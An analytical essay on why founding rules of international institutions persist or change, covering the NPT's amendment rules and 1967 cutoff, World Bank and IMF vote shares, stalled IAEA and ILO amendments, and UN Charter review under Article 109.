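1. Any party can propose an amendment, and the depositaries send it to all the others.
2. If at least a third of the parties ask for a conference (64 of 191), the depositaries must call one.
3. A majority of all parties, at least 96, must vote for the amendment. This majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. It must also include every other party that was on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the depositaries circulated the proposal.
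4. The amendment comes into force once a majority of the parties have ratified it, again including all of those states.
5. Even then, it binds only the parties that ratify it.

The Board has 35 members, normally including the five nuclear-weapon states, so about 35 governments can each block an amendment. The exact number depends on how many Board members have joined the NPT. India has often had a seat on the Board but has no say over amendments because it is not a party to the treaty.

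| | UN Charter, Article 108 | NPT, Article VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed | 129 of 193 | 96 of 191 |
| States that can each block | 5 | About 35 |
| When they can block | At ratification | At the vote and at ratification |
| Whether they change | No | The five stay the same, while the others change with the Board |
| Whom an amendment binds | Every member | Only parties that ratify it |

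Amending the NPT takes a smaller majority than amending the UN Charter, but seven times as many governments can block an amendment. Most of them are non-nuclear-weapon states, whereas every state with a veto over Charter amendments has a permanent seat to protect. Germany and Japan, for example, regularly sit on the IAEA Board of Governors, whose members can each block an amendment, so either could prevent the admission of a sixth nuclear-weapon state even if the existing five all wanted it. Article VIII protects the five from losing their status, but it also protects states that gave up the nuclear option from seeing others get a better deal.

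The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately made the treaty hard to amend, over the objections of several non-nuclear countries. Under their draft of August 1967, an amendment would have bound every party once it came into force, as it does at the UN. In October, Romania proposed that an amendment should bind only the parties that ratified it, and the two governments accepted this in their next draft. According to Timerbaev, they considered it essential to the treaty's strength that it be hard to amend.

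Romania's change protects a country from new duties it has not accepted, but it works badly when an amendment changes a definition. Suppose an amendment moved the cutoff date to 1 January 1999, which would admit India and Pakistan because both tested weapons in 1998. If 100 parties ratified it, including all those whose consent is necessary, India would be a nuclear-weapon state for those 100 and a non-nuclear-weapon state for the other 91. An exporter in the first group could legally send India uranium without safeguards, but an exporter in the second would violate Article III by doing so.

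Nobody has ever amended the NPT. NTI reports that analysts generally consider it virtually impossible, and doubt that the treaty would survive an attempt.

### Countries that got the bomb too late, or gave it up

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT. (South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, is the only other country that has not.) They could join only as non-nuclear states, which would mean dismantling their weapons and accepting safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*.

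Israel secretly became able to build a nuclear device in about 1967. Even if it had finished one in 1966, it would not have qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty's definition requires a state to have exploded a device as well as built one.

North Korea joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1985. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. Lawyers still disagree about whether it left validly. Either way, North Korea counts as a non-nuclear state under the treaty's definition, even though it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

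South Africa built six nuclear devices but never detonated one. It dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear state and admitted two years later that it had built them. Under the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, South Africa could not legally join and keep its weapons. But the definition does not explain the decision to disarm, which the Arms Control Association connects with the approaching end of apartheid.

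The break-up of the Soviet Union was a harder case. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and the Soviet Union had tested many of its bombs in Kazakhstan. Article IX does not settle which country inherits the status of a nuclear-weapon state that no longer exists. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, the three committed to joining the treaty as non-nuclear states, and Ukraine was the last to do so, in December 1994. Russia alone kept the Soviet status, as it had the Soviet seat on the Security Council, so the class still had five members.

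### India's objection

India had pressed since 1965 for a treaty that would restrain both classes. MP-IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study by an Indian defence institute, sets out the reasons India gave in 1968 for rejecting the one that emerged:

- The NPT did nothing to stop countries that already had nuclear weapons from building more of them. India called this "vertical proliferation".
- Only the non-nuclear states had to accept safeguards.
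- The promise on disarmament had no time limit, and was "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it."
- Non-nuclear states would lose the right to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. India's delegate described an American offer to sell this service as "atomic apartheid".

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained.

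MP-IDSA also describes what Indian officials wrote to each other that April. M.A. Husain, a senior diplomat, doubted that India could sustain its argument about existing arsenals, because most governments saw the treaty as a way to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He still recommended using the argument to justify not signing. A committee of senior officials suggested voting for stronger wording on disarmament and then saying it did not go far enough. P.N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests. China, a hostile neighbour, had the bomb, and India wanted to keep the option of building one.

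These notes show that India had reasons beyond its public ones, but they don't show that the public ones were wrong. West Germany and Italy also called the inspections discriminatory, although neither shared India's views on disarmament. The notes are more useful for judging the effect of the 1967 date. Better wording on disarmament would probably not have brought India in. An earlier or slightly later date would not have helped either, since India had not tested a device by 1968. Only a definition of nuclear-weapon states that included future testers could have given India what it wanted.

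### The exemption of 2008

India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Countries that export nuclear technology reacted by tightening their controls, according to the VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019). Many of them formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement with common export guidelines. From the 1990s, these guidelines barred most nuclear trade with a non-nuclear state unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India refused because some of its facilities made weapons.

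On 6 September 2008 the group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India anyway. India had promised to put more of its civilian facilities under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to testing.

The exemption did not amend the NPT, and India remained a non-nuclear state under Article IX. Suppliers could reconcile the exemption with the treaty because they read Article III as requiring safeguards on the material they sold, not on everything the buyer had. The stricter condition was in the group's guidelines, which its members could change by agreeing among themselves, without 96 ratifications or the consent of the IAEA's Board.

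India got access to fuel and reactors, which is much of what it could have gained in practice by joining. It did not get the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state or take on that status's duties under the NPT, such as the ban on transferring weapons to other countries. The arrangement was hard on the non-nuclear parties, which had given up weapons partly in return for access to the same trade. Changing India's treatment outside the treaty was much easier than changing the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, but it made an exception for India without creating a rule that other countries could use.

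### The ban treaty

The 1967 date only partly passes the test for persistence. It dates from the founding, and conditions have changed, since four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are now outside the recognized class. But demand for a new date comes mainly from outside the treaty. India wants recognition as a nuclear power, and Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that this would require amending the date. Only parties can propose amendments, and most parties with a grievance want the existing nuclear-weapon states to disarm and do not want more of them. The date survives at least partly because members still find it useful, which was a poor explanation for the persistence of the WHO's regional offices.

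The difference between the two classes' duties is a clearer case, because states have formally demanded an end to it. In 2013 and 2014, governments held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, the first with 127 states and the last with more than 150. In 2015, 107 states endorsed a pledge to fill the "legal gap" on prohibiting these weapons. On 7 July 2017, a conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

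The ban treaty prohibits nuclear weapons for all its parties, with no exception for countries that tested early. The 122 votes for it would have exceeded the majority that Article VIII requires to amend the NPT, but an amendment also needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. The 122 states avoided those vetoes by writing a new treaty.

A new treaty binds only the countries that join it, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Supporters see the ban as a way to carry out Article VI of the NPT, while the five nuclear-weapon states oppose it. The ban is a weak outside option because joining it takes nothing away from the five. Leaving the NPT would put more pressure on them, but a non-nuclear state that left would also weaken the rules that restrain its neighbours.

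### The 2026 Review Conference

The most recent review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also ended without one, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

The immediate dispute was about Iran, a non-nuclear party. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the main cause of failure was a paragraph about Iran's violations, which also stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked Iran, and accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm.

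But the text on disarmament had become much weaker before the talks collapsed. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth draft no longer contained the first draft's criticism of the expansion and modernization of arsenals, or its references to no first use and the urgency of disarmament. The fourth draft still mentioned Article VI and the ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of meaningful new steps.

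A principle deleted from the first draft directly concerned the relationship between the classes. It stated that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. When the parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, many non-nuclear states had worried that the extension would imply such indefinite possession.

Because the conference works by consensus, any party can block its final document, and Iran's opposition was enough to stop this one. Blocking a document lets non-nuclear states embarrass the nuclear ones, but not change the treaty. If a conference fails, the 1968 text stays in force, including its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so the five lose little straight away. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that if they did not keep their promises, they could not assume others would keep theirs. The next conference is in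 2031.

### Was it right to close the class?

The best argument for the fixed date is that without it, a country could gain the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state by committing the worst violation of the treaty. If the treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device, a non-nuclear party that secretly built a bomb would be violating Article II, but it could escape that article by testing the bomb. Any treaty with two classes of members, including one for AI, has this problem if members can enter the higher class by doing what the lower class is forbidden to do.

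The number of nuclear-armed countries has also stayed far below Kennedy's estimate. Nearly 30 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, and nine have them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the NPT, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) acknowledges, and harder still to say how much is due to one clause. Taiwan's programme, for example, was stopped by American pressure. India's exemption shows that a country can get some of the benefits of being a nuclear-weapon state without the legal status.

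Critics can reply that the date kept the NPT from having universal membership. Four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons are outside the treaty, if North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and so have no duty under it not to transfer their weapons or to negotiate on disarmament. This gap is serious, but it would have been hard to avoid, because those countries wanted nuclear weapons, and admitting them as nuclear-weapon states would have been unfair to South Africa and Ukraine. A separate agreement could give the four countries the same duties without recognizing them as nuclear-weapon states.

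The loss of legitimacy is a bigger problem, and the date is not the main reason for it. The founders closed the class to newcomers without setting a deadline for its existing members to disarm or making their privileges depend on progress, though they could have done either. Under their definition, a state that disarmed would still count as a nuclear-weapon state, because it would still have exploded a device before 1967. If Britain dismantled its last warhead, the NPT would not prohibit it from building another, but it prohibits South Africa, which has given up its weapons, from building any as long as it remains a party.

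## When founding rules do change: comparisons across organizations

The Security Council veto, the IMF's voting shares and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff are famous partly because they have resisted change. Scholars write much less about founding rules that members revised without trouble, so anyone who studies only the famous cases will overestimate how often rules persist. Suppose states had seriously challenged 100 founding rules and changed 80 of them. If most of the literature were about the other 20, change would look almost impossible.

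Nobody knows how often attempts to change founding rules succeed. Calculating the rate would require a list of serious attempts, including those that governments gave up early, and as of 2023 political scientists lacked a comprehensive dataset even of the successful ones.

Many amendments have succeeded, though. Members of the World Health Organization have enlarged its Executive Board five times, from 18 seats to 34. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, enlarged its Council in four steps, from 21 seats to 36. Like the Security Council's enlargement in 1965, these amendments added elected seats and took none away. They are evidence that states can complete an amendment procedure, but they provide little evidence about whether states can take a privilege from a state that wants to keep it.

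### What the comparative data measure

Large comparisons of international organizations mostly measure whether an organization survives or who has influence in it, rather than whether its rules change.

States created roughly 560 intergovernmental organizations between 1815 and 2015, and more than a third of them no longer existed by the end of that period. In a 2018 study of international economic organizations, the political scientist Julia Gray classified about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still operate but make little progress toward their goals. International organizations don't always last, but one can end with its founding rules unchanged, and its successor may copy them.

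For *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) built a database of influence in more than 60 organizations going back to the League of Nations. They find that richer countries accumulate more power where votes have a fixed price, because that price is a smaller part of their economies. At the IMF, a vote costs low-income countries 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as it costs high-income countries, which have 70% of the votes. (The IMF's own category of advanced economies is narrower and has about 60%.) This explains how a voting rule can favour the same countries for a long time without anyone defending it. It doesn't show how often members try to change such rules or how often they succeed.

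### Outside options

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that how quickly an organization redistributes influence depends on its members' outside options, meaning the workable alternatives that a dissatisfied member can turn to. A member with good alternatives can credibly threaten to leave, so the others have to accommodate it or let the organization lose relevance. When alternatives are poor, the threat isn't credible, and the old distribution of influence can last.

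Some kinds of work have better alternative providers than others. Development aid can come from governments, charities, companies or many banks, large and small. But a lender in a financial crisis has to monitor financial institutions worldwide, raise large sums at short notice, and give governments political cover for unpopular conditions. Lipscy argues that this favours a single universal institution, so he expects the IMF to change more slowly than the World Bank.

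The World Bank and the IMF are good subjects for comparison because the same conference founded them in 1944, they have nearly the same members, both weight votes by contributions, and both are based in Washington. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, uses these similarities to isolate the effect of the policy area. In the early 1980s Japan asked both institutions for more votes and more Japanese staff, and threatened to withhold money. It got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank. By 2008 Japan had 7.84% of the votes there, compared with about 6% at the IMF.

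Threats to leave often fail. In 1926 the League of Nations gave Germany a permanent seat on its Council and offered Brazil only an elected, "semi-permanent" one. Brazil left and never came back. In 1984 the United States demanded that UNESCO decisions require the support of the main contributors. The other members refused, and the United States left for nearly twenty years.

These cases are consistent with Lipscy's argument, which allows for an organization to lose members instead of changing. But this makes the argument harder to test, because both reform and departure support it. The clearest evidence against it would be an organization that kept its old distribution of influence for a long time without declining, even though its members had good alternatives.

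### The World Bank since 2008

The World Bank's recent history is a fair test of Lipscy's comparison, because the Bank is on the side he expects to be flexible. The Bank's figures in this table come from *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025), which draws on documents and more than a dozen interviews with current and former board members and staff.

| Share of votes, % | World Bank before 2008 | After the 2010 deal | After the 2018 deal | IMF today |
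|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.34 | 15.98 | 15.87 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 7.84 | 6.89 | 6.83 | 6.1 |
| China | 2.78 | 4.45 | 5.71 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 | 5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.29 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 4.0 |
| France | 4.29 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 4.0 |
| India | 2.78 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.6 |

China's share at the World Bank more than doubled in ten years. Its gain of 2.9 percentage points was about as large as the combined loss of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France. The World Bank's members also agreed on a redistribution in 2018, eight years after the IMF's last one. The evidence up to this point favors Lipscy's argument.

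But China still has a slightly smaller share at the World Bank than at the IMF, whereas Japan achieved the reverse. Redistribution also slowed. Developing and transition countries, a group that oddly includes South Korea and Singapore, gained 4.59 percentage points of the vote between 2008 and 2010. In 2018 they gained half a point, although the Bank increased its shares by more than a fifth. Part of that half point only made up for votes they had lost because some of them failed to buy the shares they had won in 2010.

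The 2020 review changed nothing. The next one, which ended in April 2026, also changed nothing, according to the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026). The Bank calculates what each member's share should be by giving a weight of 80% to the size of its economy and 20% to its contributions to the fund for the poorest countries. By this formula, 45 countries with 47.5% of the shares are under-represented, and 144 countries with 52.5% are over-represented.

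These numbers help explain why the review failed. Issuing new shares to correct the imbalance requires 75% of the votes. If voting power followed shares exactly and every under-represented country voted in favour, they would still need 27.5 percentage points from over-represented countries, more than half of what those countries hold. Staff presented 17 simulations, some of which protected developing countries from losing votes, but there was not enough support for issuing new shares. There was also not enough for raising the basic votes that every member gets, which requires 85%. Members did agree on smaller measures, such as five more places for officials on secondment from borrowing countries and extra research analysts for the directors who represent the most countries. The next review is due in 2030.

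The Development Committee does not name the opponents. With 15.87% of the votes, the United States can block an amendment alone, but it needs allies to block new shares. Japan's votes bring the total to 22.7%, so any one of the three large European members could complete the block. Vestergaard and Wade, writing before the review ended, found reasons for all of them to resist. The United States did not want China to gain, and Japan did not want China to overtake it. France and the United Kingdom risked losing the right to appoint their own board members, which the Articles give to the five largest shareholders. The interviews are anonymous, but the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026) similarly reports that the G7 countries were largely content with the status quo.

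### The right to keep one's share

Article II of the World Bank's 1944 *Articles of Agreement* adds to the difficulty. When the Bank increases its capital, each member must get a reasonable opportunity to buy enough of the new shares to keep its percentage. Suppose the Bank has 100 shares, a country owns 10, and the Bank issues 20 more. The country may buy two, which gives it 12 out of 120, or 10% as before. Its share falls to 8.3% only if it declines.

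Vestergaard and Wade describe this pre-emptive right as a veto on any loss of relative power, and want members to remove it from the Articles. Their own data suggest it is a weaker obstacle. In the 2018 deal, 92 countries, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, accepted a smaller share, and China took up almost all the shares that other members declined. The right protects members that are determined to keep their position and can pay for it, but poor countries often struggle to pay. Removing the right would be harder than an ordinary amendment, because the Articles require every member to accept any change to it.

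### What the rival banks changed

Two new development banks provided the kind of alternative Lipscy describes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed the agreement for the New Development Bank in July 2014. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had proposed, opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. Germany, France and the United Kingdom joined it even though the United States had discouraged them from doing so.

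The timing only weakly supports the idea that this competition influenced the World Bank. China gained 1.26 points in 2018, two years after the Asian bank opened, but it had gained 1.67 points in 2010, when neither rival existed. It has gained nothing in the two reviews since 2018.

One reason may be that a threat to leave works only on members who would regret the departure. Japan had money the World Bank wanted, and Vestergaard and Wade report that Japan votes almost as the United States would like. The United States could therefore give Japan more votes without losing much control. It has less reason to give China votes in return for loyalty, and may prefer that China lend through its own banks. If so, being able to go elsewhere helps an ally of the dominant member much more than it helps a rival.

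Lipscy could still be right about the longer run. *Institutional Drift* warns that if reform remains stuck, established institutions may become less effective and their actual role may change. There was little sign of this in 2025, when the World Bank was one of the few aid institutions whose funding grew.

The founders of the rival banks also wrote rules that will be hard to change. China has about 26% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where the most important decisions need 75%, so it can block them alone, as the United States can at the IMF. The five founders of the New Development Bank gave themselves equal votes and guaranteed that together they will keep at least 55%, however many countries join.

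### Amendments that members adopted but did not bring into force

Governments can also agree on a new rule and then fail to ratify it. In October 1999 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved enlarging its Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. Two thirds of the members, about 120 states, must accept the amendment for it to take effect, but by the mid-2020s only about a third had done so.

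No member has a veto over amendments to the agency's statute, and earlier enlargements of the Board came into force in 1963, 1973 and 1989. Unusually, the 1999 amendment also requires the Board and the full membership to each approve, by nine tenths, a list that assigns every country to a regional group. States disagree about whether Israel belongs in the group for the Middle East and South Asia, and about a tenth of the votes is enough to block the list. Other governments therefore have little reason to take the amendment through their parliaments. The amendment's eight new Board seats would probably also give several more countries a veto over changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because of the Board's role in amending it.

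The International Labour Organization, which brings together governments, employers and workers, has had an amendment pending for even longer. Ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body are reserved for "Members of chief industrial importance". The 1986 amendment would abolish these reserved seats and enlarge the Governing Body from 56 members to 112. It needs ratification by two thirds of the member states, including five of the ten that hold reserved seats. By 2023 well over a hundred countries had ratified it, but they included only two of those ten, India and Italy.

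In 1997, members of the labour organization voted for a second amendment to its constitution, which would let the organization abolish its own obsolete treaties. The amendment faced the same ratification rule as the first, including the requirement for five of the ten, but the ten lost nothing by it. It came into force in 2015, though even this harmless change took 18 years. Comparisons between amendments under the same rule are rare, and this one suggests that an amendment's content can matter more than the ratification threshold.

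States have also found the reserved seats easier to accept than the NPT's closed class of nuclear-weapon states, because the list of important industrial states can change without an amendment. India won a place on it in 1922, long before independence.

### Adding functions and members bit by bit

Reformers who cannot change a rule directly sometimes leave it in place and add new bodies and tasks. Long and Schulz (2022), in *Compensatory Layering and the Birth of the Multipurpose Multilateral IGO*, describe how such additions transformed the Pan American Union. The Union began in 1890 as the Commercial Bureau of the American Republics, a small office under the US State Department that published trade statistics.

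Latin American governments resented American control. In 1893 Argentina, Colombia and Mexico announced that they intended to leave, and the office could hardly have survived without them. Its director began consulting members more. The main changes after that were:

- In 1896, after further complaints, members set up a committee of five to supervise the office and recommended extending its work to economic matters in general.
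- In 1899 the committee gained formal authority over the appointment of the director.
- At a conference in 1901–02, members put the diplomats of all member states on a governing board. The US secretary of state remained its chairman automatically, but the office got an international library and responsibility for carrying out the conference's decisions.
- In 1906 Ecuador proposed that members elect the chairman. They did not agree to this, but gave the office more work on treaties and conferences.
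- In 1923 they finally made the chairmanship elective.

Long and Schulz call this compensatory layering. The dominant state wants to keep control, so it offers the others a wider range of activities and only small concessions on control. The weaker states remain dissatisfied and ask again, and each round builds on the last. Long and Schulz expect this when members see the organization as the natural place to cooperate, power is very unequal, and members disagree about how the organization should work.

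The Pan American case qualifies Lipscy's argument, because the weaker states had no rival organization to join and the rules changed anyway. They had some leverage, since an inter-American office without Argentina and Mexico would have been of little use to Washington. Weaker states may therefore be able to win rule changes without a rival organization to join, if the dominant member needs them to stay.

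The process was slow, and the United States gave up less than the new rules suggest. It paid roughly 70% of the operating budget in the early 1900s, and the American secretary of state still chaired the board two decades after the post became elective. Long and Schulz derive their three conditions from the same case they use to illustrate them. They suggest that the UN may be another example, because smaller states won a stronger Economic and Social Council in 1945 and later a conference on trade and development. Neither addition changed the veto. In the Americas, the sanitary bureau added in 1902 became a new obstacle when it later refused to merge into the World Health Organization.

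### Replacing the organization

Founders of a new organization do not have to follow the amendment rule of the one it replaces. Every state on the League of Nations' Council and a majority of those in its Assembly had to ratify any amendment to the League's Covenant. The governments that met at San Francisco in 1945 wrote a separate treaty instead, the UN Charter. The League's remaining members voted to dissolve the League in April 1946 and handed its property to the UN.

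The UN's founders dropped the League's general requirement of unanimity but kept much else, including a court with almost the same statute. They made the rules for adding permanent members more rigid. The League's Council could add a permanent member with the approval of a majority of the Assembly, and did so for Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934, without amending the Covenant. The UN Charter lists the permanent members by name, so adding one requires an amendment.

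It took a world war to replace the League, but organizations are also replaced in peacetime. About sixty of the organizations created since 1900, or roughly one in ten, directly took over the members, mandate and main functions of a predecessor.

In three cases, states got around obstacles to reform by replacing the old treaty or organization with a new one. Changing the International Sugar Council's rules required a 75% majority, which gave the United States and Britain great power over reform. In 1968 sugar exporters negotiated a new treaty that would replace the old one once countries with 60% of the exporters' votes and 50% of the importers' votes ratified it. In 2001 France and its allies replaced the international wine office after 36 of the office's 47 members had negotiated a successor without the rest. And when the World Trade Organization succeeded the old trade agreement, GATT,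 in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from GATT. Developing countries then had to accept new rules on patents and services or lose guaranteed access to the largest markets.

Powerful states can therefore replace an organization to get around weaker members, and weaker states can do the same to get around a veto. Either way, the group that leaves must be big enough to make the old organization pointless, and some members may not join the new one. The United States stayed out of both the new sugar and wine organizations, and Britain and Canada stayed out of the wine one. This is a serious limit for the Security Council, because a successor without the veto would need the great powers as members, and they could refuse to join for the same reasons they refuse to amend the Charter.

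### When change was more likely

The best-supported condition for changing founding rules is that no state whose consent is necessary loses a privilege. The enlargements of elected councils fit this condition, and so do the International Labour Organization's two amendments, which were both subject to the same amendment rule. But the condition is not sufficient. The proposed enlargement of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board takes no seat from any state, yet it stalled over a regional dispute.

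The evidence moderately supports a second condition, that the states in control need something from the dissatisfied ones. Japan could withhold money, and the Latin American governments could withhold their participation. The presence of a rival organization seems to matter less, since the World Bank's members have stopped redistributing votes while its rivals have grown. But China's conflict with the United States could also explain this pattern, and fifteen years of evidence from one institution is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

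Replacement succeeded where reformers could agree on a single text and persuade enough members to join them. This is the least secure finding, because it is based only on cases in which replacement happened. To test it, researchers would also have to count the groups that agreed on a new organization but failed to attract the other members, and those attempts leave few records.

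## Reviews, expiry dates and provisional agreements

Reformers who want to replace an organization have to persuade enough members to start again. Founders can make later reform easier by providing for revision in the original treaty. They can add a review clause, which schedules or permits a later re-examination of the founding rules. They can also give the treaty an end date, make the whole agreement provisional, or make some rules easier to amend than the rest.

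How well these measures work depends heavily on what remains in force if members fail to agree on a revision. If the old rule continues, a state that benefits from it only has to wait. If the treaty lapses, every member that needs it has a reason to settle, but those that need it least can demand the most concessions.

### The promised vote on the UN Charter

At San Francisco the smaller states got Article 109(3), but not a weaker veto or an easier amendment rule. In *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, Finkelstein traces the article to a fear that the five great powers would dominate the organization if they worked together.

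Article 109 of the UN Charter lets members hold a general conference to review the whole Charter. In 1945, calling one required the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's eleven members, so no permanent member could veto the call. Article 109(3) lowered the Assembly threshold for one occasion. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could approve it. With 60 UN members in November 1955, that meant 31 Assembly votes instead of 40.

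The promise of a later review helped doubtful governments to sign the UN Charter. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, the American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledged that the Charter could not have won acceptance without it. The San Francisco conference also recorded that a member could leave the UN if an amendment won the necessary majority but too few members ratified it.

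But all five permanent members would still have to ratify any change that a review conference recommended. The wording guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, although Sharei, in *Reviving Article 109*, describes the bargain as a commitment to review the Charter within a decade.

The Assembly voted on time, deciding on 21 November 1955 that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time" (*Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members*, 1956). The Security Council concurred on 16 December, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. The members had used the clause successfully, and the veto had not stopped them.

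UN members never set a date for the Charter review conference. The General Assembly gave that job to a committee of all the members. Ponzio (2026) notes in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that the conference was to meet under "auspicious international circumstances". The Assembly renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965. By the time of the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967), the committee was holding only two days of meetings. The Assembly then kept the committee in existence without a deadline for its next report, and it stopped meeting.

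The Cold War is the obvious reason for the delay. Delegates to a conference would have argued mainly about the veto, and the Soviet Union, whose ratification any change would need, had already voted against holding one. The enlargement of the Security Council in 1965 probably also reduced demand for a conference, since it gave the new members more seats without one. But the resolution also made delay easy. Nobody had to vote against a conference again, because members could find that the time was not right, and the Charter stayed as it was in the meantime. The preparations had one lasting product, the *Repertory of Practice*, a legal study of how UN organs have applied each article of the Charter. The Assembly ordered it in 1953 to inform the decision of 1955, and the United Nations still publishes it.

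### The present campaign for a conference

Civil society groups revived the idea at a meeting in Nairobi in 2024, and the Article 109 Coalition formally launched the next year. The coalition complains that UN reform has so far focused on cutting spending rather than rebalancing power, according to CIVICUS Lens' *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026). Brazil, India and South Africa have also jointly urged a review conference, Haner reports in the Truthdig article.

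Under the current text of *Chapter XVIII* of the UN Charter, the campaign needs 129 votes in the Assembly and the votes of any nine of the Council's 15 members. Nine of the ten elected members could supply the Council votes even if all five permanent members voted no. Sharei argues that the 1955 decision is still legally valid, in which case members might only have to set a date. A government that relied on this would probably face a long legal dispute first, because the easier threshold applied to a single session 71 years ago.

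Sharei's best evidence that permanent members can be persuaded to change position is what followed the 1963 vote on enlarging the Security Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against the enlargement, the United States and the United Kingdom abstained, and only China voted in favour. Yet all five ratified it within 20 months, and the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to none. A government's vote against an amendment in the Assembly is therefore a poor guide to what it will do later under pressure from a large majority. But the enlargement did not change the permanent members' seats or vetoes. Sharei gives no example of a permanent member ratifying the loss of a privilege, and Mint's *World leaders almost all agree on one thing* reports that none of the five shows any interest in giving up power.

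Ryan (2026) argues more modestly in *Reviewing the UN Charter* that even if an amendment is unlikely, a conference would let the other members set out the changes they want and put the five permanent members under public pressure. This is plausible, but the General Assembly's debates after each veto already apply such pressure, and it is hard to see what they have achieved. Ponzio worries that governments expect a conference to repeat the stalled talks on Security Council reform, and proposes designing a better negotiating process before anyone argues about the content. That might help 129 governments agree on a text, but it would not give Russia or the United States a reason to ratify it.

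### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union originally proposed a Non-Proliferation Treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to bind themselves forever to a bargain whose effects they could not foresee, and the draft of January 1968 included a compromise. Under Article X(2), as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the parties would meet 25 years after the treaty came into force to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

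In 1995, a majority of the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (90 of 178) could decide how long to extend it. The five nuclear-weapon states had no veto, so the non-nuclear states could outvote them on a question that mattered to both. No parliament had to ratify the result. An amendment, by contrast, needs the consent of about 35 specific governments.

However, they could vote only on how long the treaty would last. They could not move the 1967 date or add a deadline for disarmament. They had to get anything else they wanted in exchange for their votes.

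It was also unclear what would happen if no option won a majority. Ending the treaty was not among the options, but Article X(2) did not provide for it to continue by default. States that wanted to hold out for a better deal therefore had to consider the risk of damaging a treaty they relied on.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and its allies campaigned hard for indefinite extension, and Canada collected more than a hundred co-sponsors for it. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed rolling periods of 25 years with a conference at the end of each, so the parties would have faced the question again in 2020. Once it was clear that indefinite extension had a majority, the conference adopted it on 11 May without a vote, as part of a package. The non-nuclear states got:

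- a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons
- a set of agreed principles, among them "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals
- a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings (the treaty had guaranteed only the first one, and a majority had to ask for each of the others)
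- a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which the Arab states had made a condition of their support

In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the one date on which the treaty's future depended on their votes. After 1995, the treaty would continue whether or not the nuclear-weapon states kept their commitments.

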